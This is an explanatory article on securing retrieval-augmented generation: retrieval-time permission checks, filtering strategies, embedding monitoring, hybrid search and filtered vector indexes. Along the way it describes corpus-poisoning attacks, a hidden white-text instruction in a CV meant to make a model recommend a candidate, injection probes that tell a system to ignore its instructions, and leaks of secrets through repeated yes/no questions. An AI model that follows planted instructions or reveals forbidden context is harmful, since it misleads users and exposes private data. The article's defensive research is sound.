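# Defending retrieval-augmented generation: permission checks at retrieval, embedding monitoring, hybrid search and provenance metadata

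## How does a RAG system work, and where can it be attacked?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a large language model answer from documents as well as from its training data. Before the model answers, a search step finds passages in a document store that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. The technique spread because language models' training data stops at a cutoff date and doesn't include companies' internal files, and because the models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods where they lack the facts. Google and Microsoft use RAG in their search engines, and many companies use it to let staff ask questions about internal documents.

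The document store is also a weak point. Someone who can query it may see material meant for others, and anyone with write access may change what other users are told. Four defences act at or near the search step: checking permissions during retrieval, monitoring embeddings (the store's numerical representations of text) for anomalies, combining semantic with keyword search, and attaching provenance metadata, which records where each passage came from. They work against different people because of how the system is built.

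### One question, from file to answer

A company might have an assistant that answers questions about its internal documents. These include the staff handbook, project wikis and customer tickets, but also salary reviews and a draft merger agreement. Before anyone asks a question, a loader extracts the text of each file and splits it into chunks of perhaps a few hundred words. An embedding model, which is a neural network, turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of usually hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. A vector store keeps each embedding with its chunk.

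An employee now types "How much parental leave do I get?" The system embeds the question too and searches the vector store for the chunks whose embeddings are nearest. It pastes the k nearest chunks (the "top-k", where k is often between three and twenty) into a prompt with the question and some standing instructions. The language model reads all this as one text and answers that the employee gets sixteen weeks, according to the handbook.

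Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, write the same process in symbols. A retriever R takes a query q and the whole collection D and returns a small set of documents D_q. A generator G, the language model, takes q and D_q and produces the answer y:

R(q, D) → D_q, then y = G(q, D_q)

The model receives only D_q, not all of D, so an attacker who controls a handful of retrieved chunks controls much of the information the model works from, however large and clean the rest of the collection is. The retriever takes a question and a collection as inputs, but not the identity of the person asking. Unless the designer adds a permission check, the system will fetch the salary reviews for an intern as readily as for the head of personnel.

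### How the search measures closeness

The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. To compute it for lists a and b, multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products (this sum is the dot product, a · b), and divide by the lengths of both:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result ranges from 1, for lists that point the same way, through 0 to −1, for lists that point in opposite directions. Suppose embeddings had only three numbers and the question about parental leave were (2, 1, 2). The handbook's chunk on parental leave is (1, 2, 2), its chunk on sick pay is (2, −2, 1), and a guide to the office printers is (2, −2, −1). Each list has length 3 (for the question, √(2² + 1² + 2²) = 3), so every denominator is 9. The dot products with the question are 8, 4 and 0, which give similarities of 0.89, 0.44 and 0. With k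 = 2, the two handbook chunks enter the prompt and the printer guide does not. Some systems use the dot product alone, which gives an advantage to lists with greater length.

The score measures little besides similarity of topic. A chunk that wrongly says parental leave lasts two weeks would score close to the one that gives the correct sixteen. The score doesn't reflect whether a passage is true, who wrote it or who may read it.

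Computing this score for every chunk is slow in a large store, because the work grows in proportion to the number of chunks. Vector stores therefore use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which is faster but misses some of the closest chunks. Malkov and Yashunin (2016) introduced a popular method, the Hierarchical Navigable Small World (HNSW) graph, in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search*. It links each embedding to some of its neighbours and arranges the links in layers. Every embedding sits in the bottom layer, and a random draw decides how many higher layers it also appears in, with a probability that falls exponentially with height. If one in sixteen rises at each step, a million chunks leave about 62,500 in the second layer, 3,900 in the third and 240 in the fourth. A search starts in the top layer, where links span long distances, and keeps moving to the neighbour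 closest to the query until no neighbour is closer. It then drops a layer and repeats the process over shorter links. In the bottom layer it keeps a running list of the best candidates and returns the top k. The work grows roughly with the logarithm of the store's size. Malkov and Yashunin measure quality by recall, the share of the true k nearest neighbours that the search finds. A longer candidate list raises recall but slows the search. The search examines only chunks it can reach by following links, which can cause problems when the user isn't allowed to see some of those chunks.

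### Three attackers

*A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) marks two trust boundaries in this pipeline. The first is where outside documents enter the store, since an attacker may have written them and they stay there. The second is where retrieved passages enter the prompt, since from then on they can influence the output directly. Arzanipour and colleagues sort attackers by whether they can see inside the system (its model weights and embeddings) and by how much they already know of its data. That gives four types, from an outsider who can only ask questions to an insider with both access and knowledge. For choosing a defence, though, the most helpful question is what a person can do to the store, and three cases matter.

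**A user who may query the system but not read every document**, such as the intern with an ordinary account, could crudely attack it by asking for the salary reviews. A subtler attack, membership inference, aims to learn only whether a certain document is in the store. Even that can be damaging. Arzanipour and colleagues give the example of someone who questions a medical assistant to find out whether a particular diagnosis appears in its index, and so learns something about a named patient. They define the attack as a game. A referee flips a coin to decide whether to pick a document from inside or outside the collection. The attacker asks the system a question, receives the answer together with the document, and guesses where the document came from. The system protects membership if no attacker can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time. An assistant that never quotes a secret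 file can therefore still reveal that the file is in the store, if its answers change when the file is there.

**A contributor who can add or edit documents** might be an employee with access to the wiki, a customer who files a support ticket, or a stranger whose web page the system collects. This person does not need to query the assistant, because the harm comes when somebody else does. The planted text may contain a false statement or an instruction to the model. In its guidance on RAG, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, describes a job applicant who uses white text on a white background to hide an instruction in a CV telling the model to recommend the candidate. A recruiter cannot see the instruction, but the text extractor picks it up and the model may follow it.

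An administrator or an intruder with stolen credentials can **read or alter the vector store itself**, and an intruder with a copy of a backup can read it. Even if the store holds only embeddings, reading it can expose the documents, because researchers have shown that much of the original text can be recovered from embeddings. Write access is worse, because an intruder can replace a chunk's text, change the label that controls who may read it, or delete the chunk, all without passing through the checks that the loader applies to new documents.

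One person can fill more than one of these roles, and most employees are both users and contributors. The four defences divide as follows.

| Defence | Aimed at | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Permission checks at retrieval | A user who may query but not read everything | Poisoned documents that everyone may read |
| Monitoring of embeddings | A contributor, and to some extent someone who alters stored embeddings | Planted text whose embedding looks ordinary |
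| Hybrid search | A contributor whose text ranks high only in semantic search | Planted text that also shares the question's keywords |
| Provenance metadata | A contributor without a trusted source, and someone who alters stored chunks | False statements from a trusted source |

None of the four defenses stops a thief who copies the store and works on it elsewhere. They act on what goes into the index or what comes out of a search, and a thief with a copy doesn't need to search. Protecting against this requires encryption and ordinary database security.

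### Corpus poisoning and its two conditions

Researchers have given the contributor by far the most attention, and much of their work goes back to an attack from February 2024. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked how many planted texts it takes to make a RAG system give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. Their example is a system that names Tim Cook when someone asks who runs OpenAI. Their attacker could add a few texts but could not read the existing documents or query the language model. In the harder of two settings, the attacker also had no access to the embedding model.

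With five malicious texts for each target question, the system gave the attacker's answer to about 90% of the target questions. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, this success rate was 97% in the harder setting. The store held 2,681,468 clean texts, so the five malicious texts for each question made up about two in a million. The five older attacks that Zou and colleagues ran for comparison all had success rates below 70% on the same set.

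A poisoned document must meet two conditions to succeed. First, it must rank among the top-k chunks for the target question, or it never reaches the model. Zou and colleagues call this the retrieval condition. Second, it must lead the model to give the attacker's answer, which they call the generation condition. They test this by giving the model the planted text alone as context, reasoning that if the text works alone, it will probably also work alongside other chunks. The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question will rank very high but won't change the model's answer, because it doesn't contain one, while a persuasive false article may be too dissimilar to the question for the search to find it.

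For a defender the two conditions are useful because the attack needs both. Leaving aside the odd case where the model would have given the wrong answer anyway, the chance of success is

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(answer changes, given retrieval)

An attack succeeds only if the search retrieves the planted text and the model then follows it, so a 97% success rate means that each step worked at least 97% of the time. Defending the search step is worthwhile because cutting retrieval of the planted text to 10% caps the attack's success rate at 10%, even if the model always follows that text. Hybrid search, embedding monitoring and provenance checks all try to make the planted text less likely to be retrieved, or to remove it before it reaches the model.

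These numbers need some care because they come from older models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, and rest on two assumptions. The first is that the attacker knows the target question in advance, which is reasonable for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" but less so for whatever an engineer might ask a company assistant. The second is that the attacker's texts get into the store. This is plausible for a collection built from Wikipedia, since Zou and colleagues cite an earlier, conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of its documents. It is a much bigger assumption for a handbook that only two people in the personnel department can edit.

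Later attacks have relaxed some of these requirements. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, which plants only one text per question and still outperformed earlier attacks on several datasets. This matters for defences that rely on clean passages outvoting poisoned ones, and for those that look for a cluster of near-identical new texts, since a single text forms no cluster. Other attacks don't require the attacker to know the question. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, examined 135 works published up to April 2026 and found that 31 of the 64 attack papers have a broader target, such as every future question on a topic, or as much of an unknown collection as the attacker can extract. Only 2 of the 56 defence papers protect against attacks of that kind.

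The survey shows a second imbalance, which concerns contributors to the store. In 42 of the 64 attack papers, the attacker first acts by planting content before retrieval. Only 4 of the 56 defence papers intervene at that stage, by vetting what enters the store, recording its origin or tracing a bad answer back to its source. Of the other defences, 12 act during retrieval, 21 after it, and 19 through access control and privacy techniques. Nouyep and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller collection of 43 publications, where poisoning accounts for 16 of the 38 attacks they catalogue and data theft for 11. Paper counts reflect what researchers like to publish, and attacks make good papers, so neither tally measures how often anyone poisons a real company's store. They do show that researchers have tested far more ways to plant content than ways to defend against it at that stage.

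### How OWASP classifies the problem

Security teams are more likely to learn about these risks from OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications than from research papers. The 2025 edition gave the retrieval layer its own entry, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, which lists five risks. Unauthorised access and leakage between groups that share a database can result from a user's queries or from bad configuration. Anyone who can read the store can attempt embedding inversion, which recovers text from embeddings, while data poisoning comes mostly from people who contribute content. The fifth risk, a change in the model's tone caused by retrieval, involves no attacker. For example, a person overwhelmed by student debt might get a brisk repayment plan when the model alone would have shown some sympathy.

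The countermeasures in the OWASP entry overlap only partly with the four defences. OWASP recommends permission-aware vector stores with strict partitions between groups, which is nearly the same as the first defence, permission checks at retrieval. It also tells developers to accept data only from verified sources and to tag and classify what they store, and provenance metadata is one way to do that. For monitoring, it recommends tamper-proof logs of who retrieved what, but it does not mention scanning the embeddings themselves for planted items. It does not mention keyword search either.

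OWASP (2026) released the next edition on 3 August 2026. "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" keeps its name but moves from eighth (LLM08) to ninth (LLM09), according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with the project. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* gives the same order. The new entry covers AI memory and semantic search as well as RAG. In it, OWASP also warns that when customers share a system, one may be able to infer things about another's documents even with authentication in place, which is the same membership problem.

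OWASP's new ranking is better supported than the old one, because OWASP checked its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents. But its categories overlap, so ninth place does not mean that RAG is a minor risk. A poisoned document containing an instruction is also a case of prompt injection, which is first on the list, and a leaked salary review is sensitive information disclosure, which is second. When Nouyep and colleagues mapped their catalogue onto the 2025 edition, the risk they derive from corpus poisoning fell under three entries: supply chain, data and model poisoning, and vector and embedding weaknesses. A team that works through the list one entry at a time could easily assign the same planted document to three owners or to none.

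## Why check permissions at retrieval and not only when the answer is written?

Vector search ranks chunks by similarity alone, so an intern who asks what the head of sales earns will probably get that person's salary review as the top result. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the relevance-authorization gap. Keyword and hybrid search have the same gap because they also rank text by how well it matches the question. A stricter relevance cutoff doesn't help, since it removes weaker matches before the salary review.

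A safe search needs two separate tests. For a user u, a query q and a collection D, Arceo and Narsing write the set of documents that the search may return as

{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

Here θ is the relevance threshold, and P is a policy that returns "permit" or "deny" for each pair of user and document. In a top-k system, a place among the k best replaces the threshold. Suppose θ is 0.5, and the salary review scores 0.9, the handbook's table of pay bands 0.6 and the guide to expenses 0.3. The review and the pay bands pass the relevance test, but the policy removes the review, so the intern gets an answer based on the pay bands.

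The query q appears in the relevance test but not in the permission test, P(u, d). The intern can change what counts as relevant by rewording the question, but no rewording, pleading or trickery affects the result of the permission test.

The policy may be a list of names or a more complicated rule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an insurance officer who may see claim 4471 because it is in her queue, but not claim 4472. Developers can write such rules themselves or use a dedicated permission service, and OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization* guide shows how to connect one to any vector store. In both cases, Phil Windley argues in *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) that the access decision should be deterministic and made outside the language model. The decision for a given user and document is then the same every time, whatever text is in the prompt.

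### Where the check can sit

The system could apply the permission test before the search, during it, after it, or once the model has written an answer, and the formula does not specify which. The choice matters because it determines which parts of the system handle the forbidden text.

The strictest arrangement gives each group its own store, often called a namespace, and searches only the stores for the user's groups. But a document that three departments may read needs three copies, or a fourth store for that combination of readers, and the number of stores grows quickly. A more flexible method, called pre-filtering, keeps one store, attaches access labels to every chunk, and has the database apply them during the search. Most vector stores support this, but it becomes awkward when the rules are complicated or change often, because a new rule may mean relabelling every chunk it affects.

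Post-filtering is the easiest pattern to build. The search ignores permissions, and the application drops forbidden chunks before it builds the prompt. *Data Governance* rates it the weakest of these three patterns, and insufficient alone, because the store has already returned the forbidden chunks and only one filter keeps them from the model. It can also leave the user with too few passages if forbidden ones filled most of the top k. The book's example system combines all three patterns. It filters by label during the search, post-filters the results, and keeps the most restricted class of documents in a separate namespace.

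The remaining options let the model read whatever the search finds. The developer can tell the model what not to reveal, or can check the finished answer.

| Where the check sits | What the model reads | What happens if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Separate store for each group | Permitted chunks | A user placed in the wrong group can search that group's whole store |
| Filter during the search | Permitted chunks | The search returns forbidden chunks as ordinary results |
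| Filter after the search, before the prompt | Permitted chunks | Forbidden chunks, already out of the store, go straight to the model |
| Instruction to the model | Everything the search finds | The model tells the user the secret |
| Filter on the answer | Everything the search finds | The user receives the secret, perhaps in other words |

### Once the model has read the secret

An instruction such as "do not discuss individual salaries with staff outside the personnel department" is easy to add, but it leaves the salary review in the prompt. The model then has to use the rest of the prompt to be helpful while withholding this one item from someone who may be trying to persuade it to reveal it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, advise developers to treat prompts as potentially recoverable and never as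 secure storage. Their advice concerns a system's standing instructions, but it also applies to retrieved chunks, which sit in the same prompt.

Current models are fairly good at following access rules when nobody is attacking them. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests agents, which look up records themselves and so can break a rule by reading a record before establishing that access is allowed. On the 12 tasks in its controlled set that depend on access, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 86.1% of cases unaided and in all of them when its instructions included a checklist. The checklist removed nearly all premature reads across the models tested, although with so few tasks, only Doubao-Seed's improvement remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But success on 12 tasks without an attacker is weak evidence that a model would withstand an intern who spends all afternoon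 trying different phrasings. In a RAG system, the model also can't choose whether to read a chunk, because the search has already put it in the model's context.

Output filtering doesn't rely on the model to decide what to withhold, but the filter has to recognise the secret in whatever form the model gives it. If the review gives a salary of £94,000, a filter can look for that number, but it will miss "a little under ninety-five thousand", the same figure in Welsh, or a "yes" to the question of whether the salary is above £90,000. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the range of possible salaries, so eight are enough to find a figure between zero and £200,000 to within a thousand pounds, and no single answer contains anything a filter could reasonably block. In a test reported in *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a guard that stopped word-for-word copying still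 let an attacker recover nearly half of the hidden facts from one model.

Blocking the answer also allows membership inference, because a user who is refused only when asking about the merger learns that there is one. If the system checks permissions before adding the document to the prompt, the model answers as if the document did not exist, as it should for a user without access.

Sibo Liu (2026) adds in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* that redacting the response cannot undo the exposure, because the model has already read the text, and that scoring the answer cannot detect it, because the answer may be acceptable even with a forbidden fact in the model's context. A developer who inspects only answers could run a leaking system for months without noticing. The fact might then come out in a later turn of the conversation or, if the model can send email or call other software, through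 one of those channels before there is a final answer to filter.

*ARBITER* (2025), by Michele Lorenzo and colleagues, gives a rough measure of the difference. It uses language models to judge whether a question or an answer is allowed for the user's role. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect filter. Without any filter, the models scored between 0.32 and 0.43. With only an output filter, DeepSeek-r1 scored 0.55, with an accuracy of 52%. Filtering both questions and answers raised the score to 0.89 over 389 queries. A simple static filter, included as a baseline, scored higher, at 0.93 to 0.94.

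How a permission check makes its decisions matters as well as when it runs. *A Database-Independent LLM Framework for Real-Time Authorization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Yesil, Gultekin and colleagues, describes a check that runs at a sensible point, after the search and before the answer, but relies on a language model to look for signs of ownership and secrecy in the documents. The researchers tested it on 167 research posters from six organisations, after adding labels such as "confidential" to many of them, and 93% of the decisions were correct. That is useful where nobody has recorded permissions anywhere else. For salary reviews, a 7% error rate would be far too high, even if some of the errors only refuse access to people who should have it. A lookup in a permission table makes no such errors as long as the table is correct.

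Output filters are still needed for problems that a permission check can't solve. A subscriber to a licensed archive is allowed to retrieve its articles, but the operator may have to stop the model from reproducing whole chapters. A password that someone has put in the standing instructions never passes through the search, so access control at retrieval cannot protect it, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out.

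### An experiment with three tenants

Arceo and Narsing, who work at Red Hat, tested a system with and without a permission check before documents enter the prompt. They built it in OGX, an open-source framework for AI applications formerly called Llama Stack. The test used three invented tenants (customers or departments that share a system): finance, engineering and legal. Each had 100 documents of about 512 tokens (a few hundred words), with some deliberate overlap in topic.

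They varied whether the search had a permission gate and where the controlling program ran. The gate used attribute-based access control, which compares the user's attributes, such as team or role, with those a document requires, and denies access unless a rule permits it. The controlling program sends the question to the model, runs any search the model requests and returns the results. It can run on the user's side (the client) or on the company's server.

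Each of the four combinations was tested with 300 legitimate queries, 300 cross-tenant probes and 90 prompt-injection probes. In a cross-tenant probe, for example, a finance user asked for engineering documents. In the injection probes, the user told the system to ignore its instructions, impersonated someone with more authority, pretended to be debugging, or manipulated the context. A probe counted as a leak if it returned at least one chunk the user had no right to see.

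| Controlling program | Search | Cross-tenant probes that leaked | Injection probes that leaked | Median time, legitimate queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Ungated | 98–100% | 72 of 90 (80%) | 3.6 s |
| Client | Gated | 0% | 0 of 90 | 3.4 s |
| Server | Ungated | 98–100% | 56 of 90 (62%) | 7.5 s |
| Server | Gated | 0% | 0 of 90 | 6.4 s |

The near-total leakage without a gate is less surprising than it looks, because the probes asked for another tenant's documents, the documents were in the store, and no rule kept the search from returning them. In a separate benchmark with artificial embeddings and very similar documents across tenants, ungated search leaked in 52% of queries. The rate depends on what people ask and how much the tenants' topics overlap, so 98% is not a reliable estimate of the risk in an ordinary office.

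The injection probes leaked less often than the plain requests, and Arceo and Narsing attribute the leaks to normal relevance ranking. The injected wording apparently didn't help retrieval and may have hindered it, since a question padded with talk of debugging is less similar to an engineering document than a plain request for one. With the gate in place, the wording could not affect access, because the policy doesn't take it into account. The gate therefore doesn't need updating for each new malicious phrasing, as a defence that tries to recognise such phrasing does.

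Zero leaks in 300 probes is statistically compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 1%. The logic of the permission condition is a stronger reason to expect zero leaks, and the experiment mainly confirms that the software applied the condition correctly on these probes. The test used only synthetic data and a simple stand-in for the login system, so it doesn't show how often a real company's permissions are correct.

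The gate added about 19 milliseconds to a search. The round trip to the server that verifies the user's identity took about 14 of these, looking up the tenant's store took about 5, and evaluating the policy took less than one. Generating an answer took between three and seven seconds through OpenAI's service, or about 450 milliseconds on the researchers' own graphics processor, so users would hardly notice the delay from the gate.

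### Why a gate on the client's side is not enough

In the table, a gate works equally well whether the controlling program runs on the client or the server, but the probes came through an unmodified client. When the program runs on the user's machine, the server cannot enforce the check, because the program itself makes the call to the gated search. Someone who modifies the program can replace that call with an ungated search, which brings back the leakage in the first row.

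Arceo and Narsing therefore recommend running the whole loop on the server. The user decides what to ask but cannot control how the system searches, which tools it runs or what goes into the prompt. Running the loop on the server slows the system much more than the gate itself does. In their tests, which waited for complete answers, it added about three seconds to each response. At high load, the client-side version handled roughly twice as many queries per second.

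A company may not need to take on all of that. The bypass works only if the server lets any caller search without a permission check. If the server applies the policy to every search a client can reach, a tampered client gains nothing by skipping its own check, wherever the rest of the loop runs. Arceo and Narsing expect such hybrid designs, with permission checks and audit logs on the server and less sensitive steps on the client.

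A permission check on the vector store doesn't cover documents that enter the prompt by other routes. A conversation keeps earlier passages in its history, so someone who loses access to a project at noon may still get answers from chunks fetched at eleven, unless the system checks permissions again at each turn. Software tools can also bring in documents, and an agent often calls them with its own credentials, which may give access to far more than the user's would.

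### What the guarantee assumes

Arceo and Narsing state that their design leaks nothing for any query, under four assumptions. The login service must connect each user to the right tenant. Each document must carry an ownership label from the moment it enters the store, and nobody may change that label afterwards. If the vector store does the filtering, it must apply the filters correctly. These are ordinary requirements, but the guarantee depends on all four. For example, a salary review that carries a staff newsletter's label passes every check.

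The other assumption, which is deliberately pessimistic, is that the model is untrusted and may reveal anything in its prompt. The guarantee therefore holds even for a model that is easily tricked, and a company can replace its model without reconsidering who might see what. For the same reason, tenants can safely share one model, which is much cheaper than running a copy for each.

The guarantee doesn't cover an intruder who has taken over the server, an administrator with access to the machines, or side channels, such as guessing what a store contains from how long a search takes. It also doesn't cover what the model learned in training. If a company has fine-tuned a model on its salary reviews, the figures are in the model's weights, and a check at retrieval can't remove them.

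### What "exposed" means in the 86% figure

Liu and colleagues' survey of 118 papers on RAG defences cites Rohith Namboothiri's *Authorization-First Retrieval* (2026) for the much more alarming claim that post-filtering, which fetches the top k chunks first and checks permissions afterwards, "still exposes unauthorized context in 86.1% of base queries". This is hard to reconcile with the table of enforcement points above, because if a filter removes every forbidden chunk before the prompt is built, the model has nothing to leak.

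The survey's appendix describes the 86.1% as a structural leak rate, based on unauthorised chunks that the search *retrieved*, whether or not a filter later removed them. It lists leaks in the answers separately, at 41.3% and 29.5%, which Namboothiri measured by matching keywords. Those figures can't come from a system with a working filter before the prompt, unless the keywords also occurred in permitted text or in the model's training data. All the rates fell to zero when the permission check came first.

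Sibo Liu tested the distinction in a personal assistant that remembers conversations with different people and must not repeat to one what it heard from another. Across 10,000 synthetic histories, search without permission checks put forbidden items into 82% of the contexts it assembled for the model. All the arrangements that checked permissions before the prompt kept every forbidden item out, including a post-filter that ranked 20 items without regard to permission and then dropped the forbidden ones. The checks also improved the results. Search without them found 67% of the evidence the user was entitled to among its top five items, while the post-filter found 97%, because forbidden items no longer took up places. Liu's assistant ranked items by keywords and used synthetic histories, so the percentages won't carry over to a company's document store, but a working filter should still keep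 out every forbidden item.

Namboothiri nevertheless has a reason to count retrieving a forbidden chunk as a failure. Under the rule that gives the paper its name, permissions are checked first and determine which chunks the semantic search may consider. Modern pipelines often have several steps between the search and the prompt, such as a reranking model, a cache or a debugging log, and in multi-agent systems other agents may handle the results too. Any of these may read or keep a forbidden chunk before the filter removes it. So the 86.1% is best understood as the share of queries in which safety depended entirely on the later filter. It is a good argument for filtering inside the search, but it doesn't mean that post-filtering shows forbidden chunks that often to the model that writes the answer.

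### Putting the rule in the database

Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, examined what happens when the later filter has a bug. They compared a design in which application code combines search results with permissions from a separate table, and one in which a single database query searches and checks permissions. On a test store of 50,000 documents from 20 tenants, the split design leaked data in 0.2% of 1,000 queries and the single query in none. The single query was also faster for searches limited by tenant and category, taking 0.46 milliseconds against 1.77.

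The leakage result is weak evidence. A rate of 0.2% over 1,000 queries is two queries, and if both designs were equally likely to leak, both leaks would come from the same design half the time by chance. Budigi and Sirigiri also simulated the bugs that caused the leaks, and imitated the split design with separate tables in PostgreSQL, an ordinary relational database, instead of a real vector database. The 0.2% therefore measures how often a simulated bug occurred, and is very little evidence of how often companies leak documents.

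They argue for the single query because nobody can forget a filter that the database enforces. But the query they print lists the tenant and the permitted users among its own search conditions, and a programmer could leave these out of the next query. With PostgreSQL's row-level security, an administrator attaches the permission rule to the table once, and the database applies it to every query from an ordinary account, even if the programmer didn't think about permissions. By default the rule doesn't apply to the table's owner or a superuser, so the assistant has to connect through an account that is neither.

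## How can a search return only permitted passages and still find the best ones?

A permission rule in the database can keep every forbidden chunk from the user and still produce poor results. With PostgreSQL's row-level security, the database may apply the rule only after the vector index has picked its candidates. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) therefore classes row-level security as a form of post-filtering, even though no forbidden chunk leaves the database. If salary reviews fill the candidate list, the database removes them all, and the intern doesn't see the handbook's table of pay bands, which the intern is allowed to read.

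### What a post-filter loses

Suppose a user may read 2% of the chunks in a store, and the assistant's prompt has room for five. The search fetches 25 candidates, five times as many as it needs, and the filter removes the forbidden ones. If permission is unrelated to rank, each candidate has a 2% chance of being readable, so on average 25 × 0.02 = 0.5 chunks remain. The chance that none remain is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%, even though the store may hold thousands that this user could read.

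To get five permitted chunks on average for a user who may read 2% of the store, the search must fetch 5 / 0.02 = 250 candidates. It will still find fewer than five about 44% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding all five takes roughly 460 candidates. OpenFGA advises developers who post-filter to request two or three times as many candidates as they need. That suits a user who may read a third to a half of the store, but this user needs 50 times as many.

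Zhong and colleagues use the same reasoning to estimate recall. Until recall nears its ceiling, they model it as

recall = (candidates × permitted share) / k

which here gives 25 × 0.02 / 5 = 0.1. The search finds a tenth of the chunks it should.

Arceo and Narsing, whose permission gate stopped all leaks in their tests, also measured how post-filtering affects recall as a store grows. They used sqlite-vec, a small vector store that cannot filter during the search, and fetched five times as many chunks as they needed before filtering. No forbidden chunk got through at any store size, and the filter added at most three milliseconds. But recall@5, the share of the right five chunks that the search returned, fell sharply as the store grew.

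| Chunks in the store | Recall@5 | Permitted share, if the user may read 20 chunks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.2% |
| 50,000 | 0.002 | 0.04% |

Arceo and Narsing do not give the permitted share, so the last column is an inference. The four results match the formula if the user could read the same 20 chunks throughout while other tenants' documents were added. On that reading, recall would not have fallen as the store grew if the user's own documents had grown in proportion, because the share would have stayed at 20%. Small teams whose documents sit in a large shared store are therefore at risk. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that filter during the search, for which they report a recall of 1.000 at every size.

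The calculation assumes that permission is unrelated to rank, but in a company the two are often related. An engineer who asks about a circuit board will find mostly engineering documents near the question, and is allowed to read most of them. An intern who asks about executive pay will find mostly forbidden ones. In *ACORN*, Patel, Guestrin and colleagues (2024) work out how this affects the amount of work post-filtering requires. For a store of n chunks and a user who is allowed to read a share s of them, the work grows with log n + k if the permitted chunks lie close to the question, and with log n + k/s if they are spread evenly. If they lie far away, the search may have to go through all n.

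Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases*, propose a way to measure how a user's permissions relate to a question. They divide the share of the question's nearest neighbours that the user may read by the share of the whole store that the user may read, call the ratio r, and rescale it to (r − 1) / (r + 1). If the engineer may read 2% of the store but 10 of the 100 chunks nearest to the question, r is 5 and the score is 0.67. The intern may read none of the nearest 100 and scores −1, the lowest possible, so no single over-fetch factor suits them both.

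### Filtering before or during the search

The simplest form of pre-filtering finds all the chunks the user may read and compares the question with every one. The search is exact, so recall is perfect. The work grows in proportion to the number of permitted chunks. In a store of a million chunks, a search takes 20,000 comparisons for a user who may read 2% of them and 500,000 for a user who may read half. The method therefore suits users who may read only a small share of the store, for whom post-filtering works worst.

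For users with wider access, the database needs a faster index, such as the HNSW graph. Many databases first mark each chunk as permitted or forbidden, then search the graph and let only permitted chunks into the results. As Amanbayev and colleagues point out, the search still has to measure the query's distance to forbidden chunks, because the paths between permitted ones run through them. Skipping the forbidden chunks would save that work but break up the graph. If each chunk links to 16 others and the user may read 2% of them, about 72% of chunks have no permitted neighbour, and a search that reaches one of these can't continue from it.

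The databases Milvus, Vespa and Elasticsearch can avoid this by switching to an exact scan when a filter is very strict. The PostgreSQL extension pgvector leaves the choice to the database's query planner, which estimates how much work each method will take. In Amanbayev and colleagues' tests, the planner often chose the approximate index where an exact scan would have given perfect recall in about the same time. They also found that an older type of index, IVFFlat, often beat HNSW under strict filters. IVFFlat sorts chunks into clusters and searches only the nearest clusters, so it can check a chunk's label before computing its distance from the query. The tests used data on films and reviews, with numerical filters instead of permissions, but databases handle both kinds of filter in much the same way. A developer can check for the problem by running a sample of real users' questions through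 both the approximate index and an exact scan, then comparing the results.

Another approach is to account for filters when building the graph. To save space, HNSW leaves out a direct link between two chunks if the search can get from one to the other through a third. Suppose two handbook chunks on pay are connected only through a salary review. The head of personnel's search can follow that path, but the intern's search is confined to permitted chunks, so it cannot get from one handbook chunk to the other.

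*Filtered-DiskANN* (Gollapudi, Karia and colleagues, 2023) uses the chunks' labels as well as their distances to decide which links to keep, so that chunks with the same label stay connected. The labels must be available when the graph is built. Patel and colleagues put the limit at about 1,000 labels and note that a filter can only test whether a label matches. That could be enough for a company that grants access by department, but not for one where staff share thousands of files with named colleagues.

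ACORN, Patel and colleagues' method, doesn't require developers to specify the filters in advance. It gives each chunk many more links than usual, so that enough remain after the search ignores links to forbidden chunks. If the graph needs 16 usable links per chunk and the developer multiplies that number by 12, each chunk starts with 192. A user who may read one chunk in 12 then has 16 usable links per chunk on average. Below that share, ACORN switches to an exact scan. Serving a user who may read only 2% of the chunks from the graph would take 800 links per chunk, which would make the index larger and much slower to build. ACORN saves some space by dropping links that a two-step path can replace.

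A variant, ACORN-1, stores only the ordinary number of links and looks at neighbours of neighbours during the search. It took 9 to 53 times less time to build than the full version, but handled up to five times fewer queries per second. At 90% recall, the full version handled 2 to 1,000 times as many queries per second as earlier methods, with the largest gain on a store of 25 million vectors.

ACORN did less well in a later test on access control. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, measured recall of 94% to 97% for the full version and below 40% for ACORN-1, against at least 99% for indexes that held only what each role may read. They were comparing ACORN with their own design and chose ACORN's settings, so its developers might have got better results. Still, recall below 40% is a good reason for a company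 to test ACORN-1 on its own permissions before relying on it.

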